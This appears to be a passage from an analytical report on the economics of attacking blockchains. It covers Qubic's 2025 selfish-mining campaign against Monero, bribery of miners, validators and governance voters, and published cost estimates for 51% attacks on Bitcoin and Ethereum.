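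Bitcoin came close to being captured in 2014 without anyone renting or buying a majority of its hashpower. So many miners joined the mining pool Ghash.io that it passed 51%. Users threatened to leave, and the pool promised to stay below 40%. Members who dislike what a pool is doing can take their machines elsewhere, so anyone who wants to capture a coin with recruited miners has to keep them happy.

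### Qubic's campaign against Monero

Qubic is a blockchain network that uses its miners' machines for outside computing tasks. In 2025, these tasks included mining Monero, a coin designed for private payments that people can mine on ordinary computers. The Defiant's *Monero Faces Network Reorg as Community Split over Qubic’s Role* reported that Qubic's share of Monero's mining power grew from a few percent in mid-May to nearly 30% within weeks.

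Miners joined Qubic's pool for the money. According to *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025), Qubic said it sold the Monero its pool earned and spent the proceeds on bonuses for miners and on buying and destroying its own token, which tends to support the token's price. A miner could therefore earn more by mining Monero through Qubic than by mining it directly, as long as Qubic's token held its value.

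Recruiting can be much cheaper than renting. Suppose a pool on Tarn offers miners $11 per machine for each block period instead of the usual $10, and 600 of the 1,000 machines join. The pool collects 60% of the block reward, or $6,000, and pays out $6,600, so its majority costs $600 per period. An outsider that rents 1,500 machines has to pay $15,000 per period before it receives any rewards. Recruiting also takes machines away from the honest side, so the pool needs only a little over half of the existing machines, while the outsider needs more than the existing total. But the pool depends on the coin keeping its value. If the coin became worthless, the pool would still owe its miners $6,600 per period and would earn nothing.

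On August 12, 2025, Qubic announced that it had reached 51% of Monero's hashpower and reorganised the blockchain. It said it had held off on a full takeover because of an internal debate about whether this would hurt Monero's price. That explanation is plausible because Qubic was selling Monero to pay its miners.

Others doubted that it had reached a majority. Ricardo Spagni, a core contributor to Monero, argued that a pool with a real majority would have kept mining, taken all the rewards and driven everyone else out. BitMEX Research, an exchange's research arm, saw a reorganisation of only six blocks and no evidence of a double-spend. The security firm Halborn wrote that the attack "allegedly succeeded" and that around 60 blocks were discarded. A spokesperson for the exchange WhiteBIT pointed out that a large miner can replace six blocks by luck. WhiteBIT and several other services nevertheless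 paused Monero withdrawals, and the coin's price fell by about 11% between August 11 and 12.

### What Lee and Kim measured

Monero hides who receives the reward for a block, so Lee and Kim combined several kinds of evidence to identify the blocks Qubic had mined. They ran their own Monero node from September 29 to October 17, 2025, and queried public nodes for earlier blocks. From September 26, they also recorded the instructions Qubic's pool sent to its miners. Monero volunteers gave them records collected from Qubic's network, and Qubic published keys after each week that let anyone identify its rewards. Of the 13,000 blocks Lee and Kim first attributed to Qubic, 12,989 also appeared in the volunteers' records.

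In the final count, 13,782 of 58,944 blocks (23.38%) were attributed to Qubic. Its share approached or briefly passed 50% in a few individual hours, but it never reached 51% over a day or a week.

Even the hourly peaks in Qubic's share of blocks don't establish that it briefly held a majority of Monero's hashpower. Monero adds about 30 blocks an hour, so a pool with 35% of the hashpower would find at least half of them in roughly one hour out of 15 by luck alone. Lee and Kim estimated that Qubic's share of the hashpower was around 35% during several of its most active periods.

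Qubic had also presented the campaign as a demonstration of selfish mining, in which a miner keeps new blocks secret for a while and releases them at a moment when they will displace other miners' blocks. The miner loses some blocks of its own this way but hopes to waste even more of its rivals' work. Whether this pays depends on the miner's share of the hashpower, *α*, and on how often other miners side with its block when two compete for the same place. Other miners hardly ever sided with Qubic's, apparently because its blocks reached them late. In that case the standard formula for the miner's share of the accepted blocks is

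(4*α*²(1 − *α*)² − *α*³) / (1 − *α* − 2*α*² + *α*³)

This equals *α* when *α* is one third, so a miner with less than a third of the hashpower does better by mining honestly. Lee and Kim identified ten periods of likely selfish mining, in which Qubic averaged 28.33% of the hashpower. The formula predicts that a miner of that size would get 24.56% of the accepted blocks, and Qubic got 25.75%. Its share of accepted blocks was higher than its share of the hashpower in two of the ten periods, but lower overall.

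Selfish mining also has a delayed benefit. When many blocks are wasted, the record grows slowly and Monero's software makes mining easier, so a selfish miner can recover some of its losses by mining honestly afterwards. Lee and Kim estimate that this gave Qubic about 462 extra blocks in the gaps between the ten periods. Qubic still ended with 11,045 blocks, 4% fewer than the roughly 11,505 that honest mining should have yielded.

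Some of this was due to poor execution. In at least eleven cases Qubic's miners produced two blocks for the same place in the chain, which wasted work. Monero volunteers also tried to publish Qubic's secret blocks before Qubic did, and Qubic responded by encrypting its messages and holding back parts of its blocks. Lee and Kim couldn't establish whether the volunteers' efforts changed which blocks ended up in the chain.

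### What the subsidy bought

Qubic disrupted Monero during the campaign but did not gain control of it. Before the campaign, discarded branches on Monero were almost always one block long. They were longer and more frequent while Qubic was most active, and a reorganisation in September 2025 reached 18 blocks, compared with six in August. This is at most the mildest grade of capture set out earlier, a brief reorganisation. Qubic never held the kind of majority it would have needed to censor payments for days.

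After the September reorganisation, people in the Monero community proposed checkpoints, which are recent blocks that participants' software would not replace. Checkpoints would stop deep reorganisations even by miners with a majority of the mining power, but someone has to publish them, and everyone else has to trust that publisher to some extent. Lee and Kim discuss another group of proposals, in which the software would give less weight to blocks that arrive suspiciously late. These proposals depend on assumptions about how fast blocks from honest miners travel.

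Qubic's campaign did little lasting damage to Monero's standing. Monero's price on October 17 was 1.0% below its level on August 1. Its hashpower set a high in January 2026 and was within 5% of it in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026), so the campaign did not drive miners away for good. Qubic's token rose by nearly 30% in the week of the announcement, but by October 17 it was 43.2% below its price at the start of August.

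Qubic's most likely return was publicity. In *Qubic attack on Monero*, a post on a Bitcoin developer forum, Zawy called the campaign a costly advertising gimmick, and Lee and Kim also think the attention may have been worth something to Qubic. Qubic could benefit from appearing to threaten Monero whether or not it did any harm, unlike Kroll and colleagues' Goldfinger attacker, who wants the target to fail. A network's designers would have had trouble counting that benefit in the value of a successful attack, because Qubic could get it without succeeding.

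Zawy argued more broadly that a coin is secure only if its miners' machines can't earn a significant profit elsewhere. Monero was designed to be mined on ordinary computers so that many people could take part, but this also let Qubic recruit machines whose owners had little to lose if Monero failed. Another contributor to the forum replied that specialised chips are vulnerable too, because governments could seize the few factories that make them. The evidence from Monero only partly fits Zawy's argument. Qubic attracted a lot of hashpower quickly, but its average share stayed below a quarter even with a bonus on offer.

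### Victims who fight back

Moroz and colleagues model the war of attrition between an attacker and a victim that retaliates as a game in which the two take turns to strike or give up. Each strike has a net cost, *c*, and lowers the coin's price, so the disputed payment, initially worth *v*, loses a fraction *γ* of its original value each time. A victim that gives up also suffers a reputational loss, *r*, while an anonymous attacker can give up without penalty.

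Suppose an attacker reverses a $500,000 payment to an exchange on Tarn. Each strike costs $90,000 and takes $50,000 off the value of the disputed coins, and the exchange would lose $60,000 worth of reputation by giving up. After eight strikes, four on each side, the coins are worth $100,000. The attacker could make $10,000 by striking again if the exchange then gave up. But the exchange would spend $90,000 to recover coins worth $50,000, because losing $40,000 is better than losing $60,000. The ninth strike would therefore be wasted. The same reasoning applies to each of the attacker's earlier strikes, including the first, so an attacker that can work this out never starts.

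Moroz and colleagues prove that this outcome is an equilibrium whenever *r* is greater than *γ* × *v*, as in the example, where $60,000 is greater than 10% of $500,000. The threat of retaliation can therefore protect a payment far larger than the cost of a single attack. The threat is also available for the coins that need it most, because hashpower that is easy for an attacker to rent is equally easy for the victim to rent.

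In February 2020 the Reorg Tracker detected eight reorganisations of Bitcoin Gold, four of which looked like counterattacks. In one case the two sides exchanged four strikes, and in two others the fight ended after a single counterattack. Nobody knows who the two sides were, and Moroz and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. It shows that victims can fight back, but it also counts against the prediction that nobody will attack. Either these attackers didn't expect a counterattack or they thought they could outlast it.

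The assumptions are fairly demanding. The profit from striking has to shrink each time, which is doubtful if the coin's price doesn't fall, although the cost of borrowing more money for each round could have the same effect. An attacker that robs several exchanges at once has more at stake than any one of them, so it may fight for longer unless they act together. Each round also rewrites the transaction record for everyone else, which would help an attacker that wanted to make the coin unusable.

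### Waiting longer

Attackers struck Ethereum Classic three times in a single month, although an earlier model of Bitcoin's incentives implied that an attacker would have no reason to rewrite the record as long as honest mining was profitable. Badertscher and colleagues, who were building on that model, began with this discrepancy. The model put no practical limit on how long someone could mine, so a patient miner could always match the proceeds of a double-spend by mining honestly for longer. Adding the price of the machines to the model didn't change the result.

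One model assumes that mining rewards shrink over time until honest mining is no longer profitable. The shrinking represents either inflation or an attacker that doesn't plan to stay long. Under this assumption, an attack is profitable when the gain from rewriting the record exceeds the cost of gathering a majority of mining power plus the honest income the attacker gives up. With figures based on Ethereum Classic in February 2021, an attacker with a one-week horizon could profit by renting machines but not by buying them at $3,000 each. Over 40 weeks, buying was far more profitable than renting. The one-week result is consistent with the use of rented hashpower in the 2020 attacks.

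An attacker that mines for too long loses money even after counting its prize, so there is a limit to how many blocks a profit-seeking attacker would rewrite. Recipients could defend themselves by waiting for that many blocks on top of the usual number, which would make rewriting the record unprofitable even for an attacker who can gather a majority of the mining power. Binance did something similar by trial and error when it raised the number of blocks it waited for from 12 to 20 after a 15-block reorganisation of Bitcoin Gold.

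Calculating the wait requires an estimate of what an attacker could gain, and a larger gain means a longer wait. An exchange can limit how much a thief could take from it by capping deposits, but it cannot know how much someone else would pay to discredit the coin. The guarantee also covers only rewriting of the record, not censorship of payments by a majority of mining power.

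## Paying validators and token voters instead of outspending them

Qubic's bonus persuaded miners to move their machines to its pool. In a bribery attack, someone pays existing miners or validators to break the rules. The attacker only has to cover what they expect to lose by helping, which can be a small fraction of what their machines or coins are worth. It doesn't have to buy or rent any machines or coins itself.

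### Why small participants sell cheaply

The cryptographer Joseph Bonneau warned in 2016 that an attacker could use bribes to buy a majority of a coin's hashpower for a short time, and would have no long-term interest in the coin's health. The bribed miners would still have that interest, so they ought to demand a high price. Budish estimates that an attacker would have to pay them everything they stood to lose if the coin collapsed.

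Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, showed that this is far more than necessary when the miners are small. A miner that turns down the bribe still loses its future income if enough others accept. So the bribe only has to cover the extra risk that the miner creates by joining:

payment needed = income given up during the attack + (loss if the attack succeeds × change in the chance of success)

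Suppose 100 miners own Tarn's 1,000 machines, 10 each, and a successful attack would make the machines worthless. Each miner would then lose $1 million. The attacker needs 60 miners for 20 block periods, and each would give up a total of $2,000 of ordinary income over that time. Compensating all 60 in full would cost $60.12 million.

But suppose each miner thinks that its own machines raise the attack's chance of success by one percentage point. By joining, it expects to lose 1% of $1 million, or $10,000, plus the $2,000. Any offer above $12,000 leaves it better off, so the attacker can recruit all 60 for slightly more than $720,000. If the attack succeeds, it destroys $100 million worth of machines, including $60 million worth owned by the miners who took the bribe. No miner could have saved its machines by refusing alone, even though all 60 would have been better off if they had refused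 together.

Bribing the owners of the same 600 machines costs more when there are fewer owners. In the table, a miner's effect on the chance of success equals its share of the hashpower, except in the last row, where one miner decides the outcome.

| Machines per miner | Miners needed | Loss per miner if Tarn collapses | Effect of each on the chance of success | Total bribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
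| 10 | 60 | $1 million | 1 percentage point | $720,000 |
| 100 | 6 | $10 million | 10 percentage points | $6.12 million |
| 600 | 1 | $60 million | 100 percentage points | $60.12 million |

Small miners are the cheapest to bribe because most of the damage from taking a bribe falls on other people. This is a problem for blockchain designers, who usually want many small miners so that nobody can control the record alone.

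The price also depends on what miners believe. If they all think the attack will succeed whatever they do, the attacker doesn't have to pay the second part of the payment, and the bribe on Tarn falls to $120,000, which covers the miners' lost income. If they expect a close contest, each miner's choice is more likely to affect the outcome, so each will ask for more.

Newman also built a more detailed model, in which miners can change sides after every block, and applied it to Bitcoin at 2023 prices. The attacker rewrites 150 blocks, about a day of payments, with help from miners who together hold 60% of the hashpower and no more than 5% each. The expected cost is less than 12,200 bitcoin, or about $310 million, whereas paying miners for all their lost future income would cost more than 1.2 million bitcoin. If the miners who join hold 80% of the hashpower and no more than 3% each, the expected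 cost falls to about $33 million.

The attacker has to be able to promise far more than it expects to pay. In the worst case, the bribes in the first example reach about $60 billion, and miners will only join on these terms if they believe the attacker would pay. Newman suggests that the attacker might buy insurance, but doesn't say who would insure it. The shares are also guesses because, as Newman notes, the ownership of mining machines is a closely guarded secret. With 60% of the hashpower, rewriting 150 blocks takes about 750 block periods on average, or more than five days, which gives exchanges and developers time to react.

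### Promises that may never have to be paid

Some bribes cost the attacker nothing if people believe the offer. Buterin described this idea in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015) and credited it to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. His first example was a system in which people vote on a fact and earn a reward for agreeing with the majority. Some oracles that report outside events to blockchains work similarly.

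Suppose a system pays voters $10 each for choosing the winning answer. An attacker promises $11 to everyone who votes for a false answer, but only if the true answer wins. A voter who expects the true answer to win earns $10 by voting for it and $11 by voting for the false one. A voter who expects the false answer to win earns nothing by telling the truth and $10 by lying. Lying pays better in both cases, so voters who care only about money all lie. The false answer then wins, the system pays them $10 each, and the attacker owes them nothing.

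If 400 out of 1,000 voters lie, the true answer still wins and the attacker owes those 400 voters $4,400. The attacker owes the most when the attack narrowly fails. It therefore needs enough money to make its promise to pay believable, even if it never spends any.

Buterin applied the same reasoning to proof of work, where miners on a losing branch earn nothing. An attacker could promise miners who joined its branch slightly more than their lost rewards if that branch lost. The amount promised depends on the rewards for the disputed blocks, not on the price of mining machines. Buterin concluded that in this sense proof of work had almost no security margin.

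Deposits can make bribery more expensive. If voters on the losing side of a close vote forfeit a large deposit, the promised bribe has to exceed the deposit and the reward combined. An attacker would then have to show that it had the resources for a full majority attack. Buterin also considered an agreement among voters to split their votes so that the truth narrowly wins and some of them still collect the bribe. Such an agreement tends to fail because each voter earns more by always voting for the bribed side.

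Proof of work has nevertheless survived. Buterin suggested that there may be enough altruistic miners to leave an attacker unsure of success, and added that anyone who accepts this defence of proof of work must also accept it for simple versions of proof of stake.

### What bribes might buy on Ethereum

Slashing makes some bribes much more expensive. A validator that helps finalise a conflicting history can lose its stake whether or not the attack succeeds, while one that refuses keeps its stake if the attack fails. Even a very small validator therefore has a lot to lose by joining. Newman expects a bribe for this kind of attack to cost close to the full compensation in Budish's estimate, as long as validators don't expect the attack to lower the price of ether. If they thought the attack would succeed and make ether worthless, losing their coins would matter little to them.

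Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, studied misbehaviour that slashing doesn't punish. They calculated that a briber could displace one newly published Ethereum block for less than 0.09 ether, or about $334 at the time. Validators had about $115.3 billion staked at that point.

The bribe is small because it only has to exceed the reward for a few votes. One in 32 validators votes in each 12-second slot, and each earns very little for it. A validator that votes for the previous block instead of the newest one hasn't cast conflicting votes, so it keeps its stake.

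The calculation assumes that validators either accept any profitable bribe or always follow the rules. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues vary the proportions but don't estimate how many real validators are of each kind. Under their formula, a briber with hardly any stake of its own needs more than half of the other validators to be willing to take bribes. The briber must also already be a validator, and the software must have picked it to propose the two blocks after the one it wants to remove.

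Displacing one block changes a few seconds of history but gives the attacker no lasting control. A payment that drops out can usually go into a later block, and blocks that are already final don't change. Removing a block can still be profitable, since the order of trades in it may be worth more than the bribe. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues say that the total stake is a fair measure of what protects Ethereum from a long-term takeover, but they object to treating it as the price of every attack.

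Soóki-Tóth and colleagues also considered a briber that pays other validators to leave. Their example is an organisation that holds about 24% of the stake and wants to reach 33%, close to the share that can stop new blocks from becoming final. It would have to offer each departing validator about 9.23 ether, or roughly $34,000 at July 2025 prices. That is less than a third of the 32 ether each validator deposits, because the validator gets its deposit back and only needs compensation for future rewards. They valued those rewards over about nine years, discounted at 8% a year.

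As validators leave, the rewards for those who remain go up, so the last one to leave requires the largest bribe. That bribe is 9.23 ether, and the model assumes everyone is paid the same amount. It also assumes that the validators who would take a bribe are identical and can see how many others have accepted, and it ignores the queue validators must join before withdrawing. In reality, a validator might take the money and then sign up again under a new address.

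Even in the model, the briber's larger share of the staking rewards never covers the cost of the bribes, so the result applies mainly to attackers who can profit some other way or have a reason to disrupt Ethereum.

Soóki-Tóth and colleagues suggest several defences. Higher rewards for honest validators would make every bribe more expensive, but would probably increase inflation. Rewards for reporting bribes would reduce trust between buyers and sellers. If blocks became final almost immediately, nobody could pay to displace them. A longer wait for withdrawals would make leaving more expensive.

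### Money in place of compromised validators

An attacker can also pay validators to change the order of transactions without removing any of them. Order matters in blockchain trading because someone whose transaction runs just before a large purchase can buy first and sell at the higher price. *Competition, Collusion, and Corruption* (Mirzaei, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks on six newer consensus designs in which all the validators propose blocks at the same time. The experiments ran the real software on small networks, usually of 13 validators, with the bribed validators programmed to cooperate.

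The paper's clearest bribery result came from a design called Bullshark. The attacker tried to get its blocks placed ahead of a chosen victim's, which would happen 50% of the time under a fair ordering.

| Who takes part on Bullshark | Attacker's block comes first |
|---|---|
| One malicious validator alone | 38.1% |
| Four malicious validators | 58.2% |
| One malicious validator and three honest ones it has paid | 66.3% |

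For the attack to work, several validators must refuse to support the victim's block. Refusing also weakens a validator's own position, so a lone attacker did worse than if it had done nothing. Paid validators were weakened too, but their blocks didn't count towards the attacker's score, while the blocks of all four malicious validators did. Part of the advantage of paying validators over compromising them therefore comes from how Mirzaei and colleagues scored the attacks.

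The attacker's measured gain also depends on which blocks are compared. The table compares the blocks the attacker aimed at the victim with the victim's blocks they targeted. When Mirzaei and colleagues scored the same bribery run by whether the attacker got ahead of the victim within a single round, the gain fell from 16.3 to 10.1 percentage points. When they compared all the attacker's blocks with all the victim's, the gain became a loss of 1.9 points.

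The same payments did not help the attacker on Mysticeti, another design. Its validators can refer to a block as soon as it arrives, without waiting for others to endorse it, so withholding support has little effect. The attack that worked relied on the timing of the attacker's own blocks and needed no helpers, so it succeeded 76.1% of the time with or without the bribe.

These tests show that an attacker who needs a coalition of validators can pay them instead of controlling them. The paid validators did only what an honest validator was free to do, so nothing in the blockchain's own record revealed that anyone had paid them. The tests don't show what a bribe would cost, because Mirzaei and colleagues left prices out, and they covered only reordering transactions, which is much less than capture.

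### Votes that people have bought or borrowed

Nobody in these studies paid a real validator. Token governance offers a better record of what happens when people acquire votes, because token holders vote on real decisions and some of them openly sell or lend their votes. In three of the four cases below, people gained influence by using votes that came with purchased, deposited or borrowed tokens, without paying voters.

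Steem was a social media blockchain whose token holders elected its 20 main block producers. In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the blockchain network Tron, bought Steemit, a company that held about a fifth of the tokens. The elected producers froze those tokens to stop Sun from voting with them. In early March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex voted with tokens their customers had deposited, and Sun's candidates replaced the elected producers. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes after a public outcry. Many users then moved to Hive, a copy of the blockchain that left out Steemit's tokens.

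Most of Steem's voters had no say in the change, so nobody had to persuade them that it was harmless. In Newman's model, a participant compares a payment with its own expected loss, but an exchange that votes with its customers' deposits passes most of the loss on to them.

In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion to gain voting power in Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency on Ethereum. The loans gave it more than two thirds of the votes for a few seconds, which it used to approve its own proposal and empty the project's reserves. Beanstalk lost about $180 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $80 million. The attacker's net cost was very small because it borrowed and repaid the money within a single transaction. Beanstalk later relaunched with a committee of signers to carry out its decisions, which made it rely more on trusted people.

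The third case is harder to judge. Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, sends disputed results to UMA, an oracle whose token holders vote on the answer. In March 2025, UMA's voters decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries had not yet signed one. People had traded about $7 million on the question. Critics pointed to a large holder that had cast about 5 million tokens, around a quarter of the votes, through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds, saying the market itself had not failed.

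The result fits Buterin's worry about systems that reward voters for siding with the majority, because other voters have a reason to follow a large holder they expect to win. But it isn't evidence of a bribe, since the holder voted with its own tokens. The holder would also have cast the same votes whether it misread the question or was trying to profit from it.

The clearest prices come from Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum that token holders govern by voting. According to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*, a buyer paid 5 ether (about $10,000 at the time) for the votes of 19.3 million tokens worth around $6.5 million. The buyer used them to support a candidate for a new oversight committee. The candidate said they had not asked for the votes.

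The candidate lost, finishing fourth of 12 in a vote for three seats that closed on April 3, 2025, according to the tally in Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo*. The candidate received 26.31 million votes, while the person in third place received 40.74 million. If all 19.3 million bought votes went to the candidate, they lifted the candidate from sixth to fourth. A delegate who analysed the result in *DAO Discussion*, a thread on Arbitrum's forum, pointed out that the purchase could have decided the election if there had been five seats.

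The buyer paid about 0.15% of the tokens' value. Newman's reasoning helps explain why holders might accept so little. They keep their tokens and lose money only if selling their votes changes the result and that result lowers the token's price. A holder who thought there was a 1% chance of changing the result, and that the token would then fall by 15%, would expect to lose 0.15%.

This price is a poor guide to the cost of capturing a treasury. Colebrander and Nave report in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* that the marketplace that sold the votes usually charges about 1% of what a proposal's beneficiary expects to gain. Its team also chooses which proposals to list and can vote against those it considers harmful. So the $10,000 was the price of influencing a decision that the marketplace's team considered safe to list. That protection depends on the judgment of a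 small team, the kind of trusted operator these systems are meant to work without.

Paying for votes is also common in parts of token governance. Colebrander and Nave found that another market had handled $35 million in payments from projects that wanted token holders to direct rewards to them. Most of these payments have nothing to do with capture, but they show that many token holders will sell their votes when a market makes it easy and nobody treats it as misconduct.

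### Why people might refuse a bribe

The models mostly assume that people accept any profitable bribe, but some validators and miners may refuse. The survival of proof of work is weak evidence for this, since perhaps nobody has made a serious offer. Newman doubts that miners are so principled, because few of them left F2Pool, a large mining pool, after it manipulated the timestamps of its blocks for extra profit. But in 2014, threats to leave another pool, Ghash.io, led it to promise to shrink. Both cases are indirect evidence, because nobody offered the miners a bribe to attack.

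Operators with known names have more to lose. Newman argues that organising an attack in the United States would probably count as market manipulation, and that even taking part might lead to civil or criminal liability, but cites no prosecution that would test this view. That risk should strongly deter a registered company with customers, but have much less effect on someone who is anonymous or out of reach of the courts.

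However, a large operator can be cheap to bribe if it runs machines that belong to other people. Suppose a pool on Tarn controls 600 machines owned by its members, and its operator keeps 1% of the earnings. If Tarn collapsed, the members would lose $60 million, but the operator's share of the loss would be only about $600,000. A bribe too small to tempt someone who owned 600 machines could therefore tempt the operator. The main risk to the operator would be that its members found out and left.

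Binance and Huobi reversed their votes on Steem when people objected, but the elected producers had already lost their places, so the reversal did not prevent the takeover. It still suggests that a company with customers may stop cooperating once its reputation is under pressure, which helps more against lasting control than against an attack that is over in minutes.

Reputation works only if people can find out who took part. In the Arbitrum thread, the governance team of Lampros DAO, a group of delegates, opposed a ban and argued that an open market had let everyone see who bought votes and for whom. Others warned that a ban would hide the trade. But Arbitrum's ballot was secret, and people learned whom the bought votes had supported because the candidate told them. Another delegate, writing in *DAO Discussion*, asked who would investigate an anonymous buyer and how anyone could be sure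 it had no connection to a candidate. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues think that public payments may deter validators, but that privacy technology could hide the payments.

Participants could also agree to refuse an attacker's payments. An attack on proof of work would fail if miners with a majority of the hashpower kept to the agreement. But Newman argues that miners have trouble making promises others can rely on, and that an attacker could change its offer in response, for instance by paying more until the agreement broke down. Newman conjectures, without proof, that an attacker could overcome any such agreement at no greater cost. Newman also thinks the threat of a counterattack, which protects payments in the model by Moroz and colleagues, would not stop someone who profits from a fall in the coin's price, because each round of fighting lowers the price further.

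The best evidence for coordinated refusal comes from a second purchase of Arbitrum votes in 2025, described in the security firm blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*. The firm bought votes for itself in the election of the Security Council, a 12-member group that can make emergency changes to the network. It paid 1.4 ether and announced the purchase within minutes, calling it a stress test and offering to resign if it won. Delegates who had held back some of their votes used them to push blockful out of the top six, and it was not elected.

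The defence worked, but under favourable conditions. The buyer identified itself and disclosed the purchase while voting was still open, whereas a hostile buyer would have had good reason to keep quiet until the vote closed. Enough delegates also had votes left to respond. One of blockful's critics, the delegate team Entropy, said that without those reserved votes the market might have seen the purchase as a successful attack.

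## Published prices for the largest networks, and why they disagree

Newman's estimate of about $310 million for rewriting a day of Bitcoin payments assumes that the attacker can find enough miners willing to take a bribe. An attacker who can't has to buy machines or coins, and most published prices for capturing Bitcoin or Ethereum are for such purchases. For Bitcoin, they range from about $5 billion to almost $35 billion. The estimates include different costs, and several are for a purchase that would not give an outsider a majority.

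### The main estimates

*Breaking Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, a newsletter from the blockchain data company Coin Metrics, introduced a February 2024 paper by three of the company's researchers on the cost of attacking Bitcoin and Ethereum. The researchers estimated that the machines needed to control a majority of Bitcoin's mining power would cost roughly $5 billion to more than $20 billion, depending on the hardware. Coinspeaker's *51% Attacks on Bitcoin and Ethereum Won't Be Possible Any Further* reported that an attacker would need 7 million machines, and that the most profitable double-spend in the paper would bring in $1 billion after the attacker had spent $40 billion.

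*Attacks on Bitcoin and Ethereum now 'economically unfeasible'* (The Block, 2024) reports researchers' estimate that 34% of Ethereum's stake would have cost an attacker $34.39 billion on December 31, 2023, when ether traded at $2,279. The attacker would have had to wait until June 14, 2024 to reach that share.

Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, reached a much lower figure for Bitcoin, $6.06 billion, in *Gold and Bitcoin* (September 2025). He took Bitcoin's hashpower in July 2025 as 600 exahashes per second (one exahash is a quintillion tries at the mining puzzle) and calculated the cost of 51% of it. The 1.53 million machines needed, at $3,000 each, cost $4.59 billion. Data centres add $1.34 billion, and a week of electricity and other running costs adds $125 million. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) reproduces the calculation.

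In April 2024, Soroush Farokhnia and Amir Goharshady estimated that the machines needed for a majority of Bitcoin's hashpower would cost $6.77 billion, excluding electricity, and argued that a bet on a falling price could pay for them. David Rosenthal defended Bitcoin in a reply, *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (DSHR's Blog, 2025). He considered an attacker with 30% of the hashpower that mines in secret until a lucky run lets it replace six blocks. The attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding within 34 days. Machines, interest and running costs would come to at most $7.66 billion, and data centres would add about $27 billion.

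Two estimates use prices from 2026. Wang, Wu and Neumueller (2026) estimate in *LASB* that the hardware and energy for an attack on Bitcoin would cost $24.1 billion. Schwab Asset Management's *Valuing Crypto Through the Lens of a 51% Attack* gives $5.2 billion for machines and about $10 billion for power connections, cooling and buildings.

| Estimate | Prices from | What the cost covers | Cost | Income considered | What an outsider would get |
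|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Metrics, Bitcoin | Early 2024 | Machines | About $5 billion to over $20 billion | Double-spending | A majority |
| Coin Metrics, Ethereum | December 2023 | Stake | $34.39 billion | None in this figure | Power to stop blocks becoming final |
| Harvey, Bitcoin | July 2025 | Machines, data centres and one week's running costs | $6.06 billion | A bet on a price fall | 34% of hashpower |
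| Rosenthal, Bitcoin | December 2025 | Machines, interest and 34 days' running costs | Up to $7.66 billion, plus about $27 billion for data centres | A bet on a price fall | 30% of hashpower and probably one six-block reorganisation |
| Wang and colleagues, Bitcoin | January 2026 | Hardware and energy | $24.1 billion | A bet on a price fall | 34% of hashpower |
| Schwab, Bitcoin | June 2026 | Machines and sites | About $15.2 billion | Mining rewards and double-spending | 34% of hashpower, or 22% after two years of building |

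These costs do not subtract the resale value of the machines, which would be low after an attack that destroyed Bitcoin. The sites would keep more of their value, and Rosenthal suggests that the attacker could use them for AI afterwards.

### Why 51% of today's hashpower falls short

Harvey, Wang and colleagues, and Schwab all multiply Bitcoin's existing hashpower by 51%, but an outsider's machines add to the total. If the existing miners carry on, an attacker who adds 51 machines to a network of 100 controls 51 of 151, or 34%. Schwab acknowledges this about its own figure. Even if a fifth of the honest miners left, the attacker would have only 39%, and would need to add about 85% of today's hashpower to get a majority. If nobody left, it would need to add more than 100%, as in Budish's model, or about twice as many machines as Harvey counted.

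An attacker with 34% could carry out only short, infrequent reorganisations. Rosenthal's attacker, with 30%, would wait 17 days on average to replace six blocks once.

The 51% figure does fit an attacker who takes over machines that are already mining. Wang and colleagues found that the ten largest publicly traded mining companies together ran about 370 exahashes per second in late 2025, close to the 382 they set as the target for control. Buying those companies would take a long time and involve public filings and shareholder consent. Mining pools are more concentrated. Schwab reports that four of them handled roughly 70% of Bitcoin's hashpower in June 2026, but their members can leave. About half of the hashpower at Poolin, a large pool, reportedly left soon after it froze withdrawals in 2022.

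The Ethereum estimate does account for the attacker's own stake increasing the total. At $2,279 each, $34.39 billion buys about 15 million ether, roughly half as much as everyone else had staked at the time, which gives the attacker 34% of the new total. That share is enough to block finality for a time but well short of the majority needed to control what Ethereum records.

### Sites, machines and rewards

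Most of the gap between Harvey's $6 billion and Schwab's $15 billion comes from the cost of sites. Harvey's $1.34 billion for sites would have to cover about 5.4 gigawatts of machines, or about $250,000 per megawatt. Schwab allows $1.2 million per megawatt plus 25% for supporting equipment, six times Harvey's figure. Rosenthal's $27 billion is higher still because it is based on the cost of a planned Meta data centre for AI. That cost is probably too high for mining, since AI machines need more elaborate cooling and networking.

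The $24.1 billion estimate is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues expect the attacker to need about 1.4 million machines, so their total comes to around $17,000 per machine, while Harvey and Schwab both assume a price of about $3,000. Sites at Schwab's rate would account for less than half of the total. A shortage of machines might explain much of the rest. Wang and colleagues note that mining machines became three to five times more expensive when demand surged in 2017 and 2018. Schwab's estimate may be too low, because it uses the price of a standard Antminer S21 but assumes it performs 270 trillion calculations a second, and Harvey's figures give the S21 only 200 trillion.

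Even the size of the network is uncertain. Nobody can count Bitcoin's machines, so analysts estimate their combined hashpower from how quickly blocks appear. On December 30, 2025, Rosenthal used about 1,120 exahashes per second. Wang and colleagues used 750 for January 8, 2026, nine days later. Their figure is about a third lower, which lowers the estimated cost of the machines, the sites and the electricity by about as much.

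Of these sources, only Schwab works out mining rewards in detail. An attacker with 34% of the hashpower and electricity at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour would earn about $1.8 million a day after paying for power, as long as Bitcoin's price held. At that rate, it would take 23 years to recover the cost of the machines and sites. Either a 30% fall in Bitcoin's price or electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would turn the profit into a loss.

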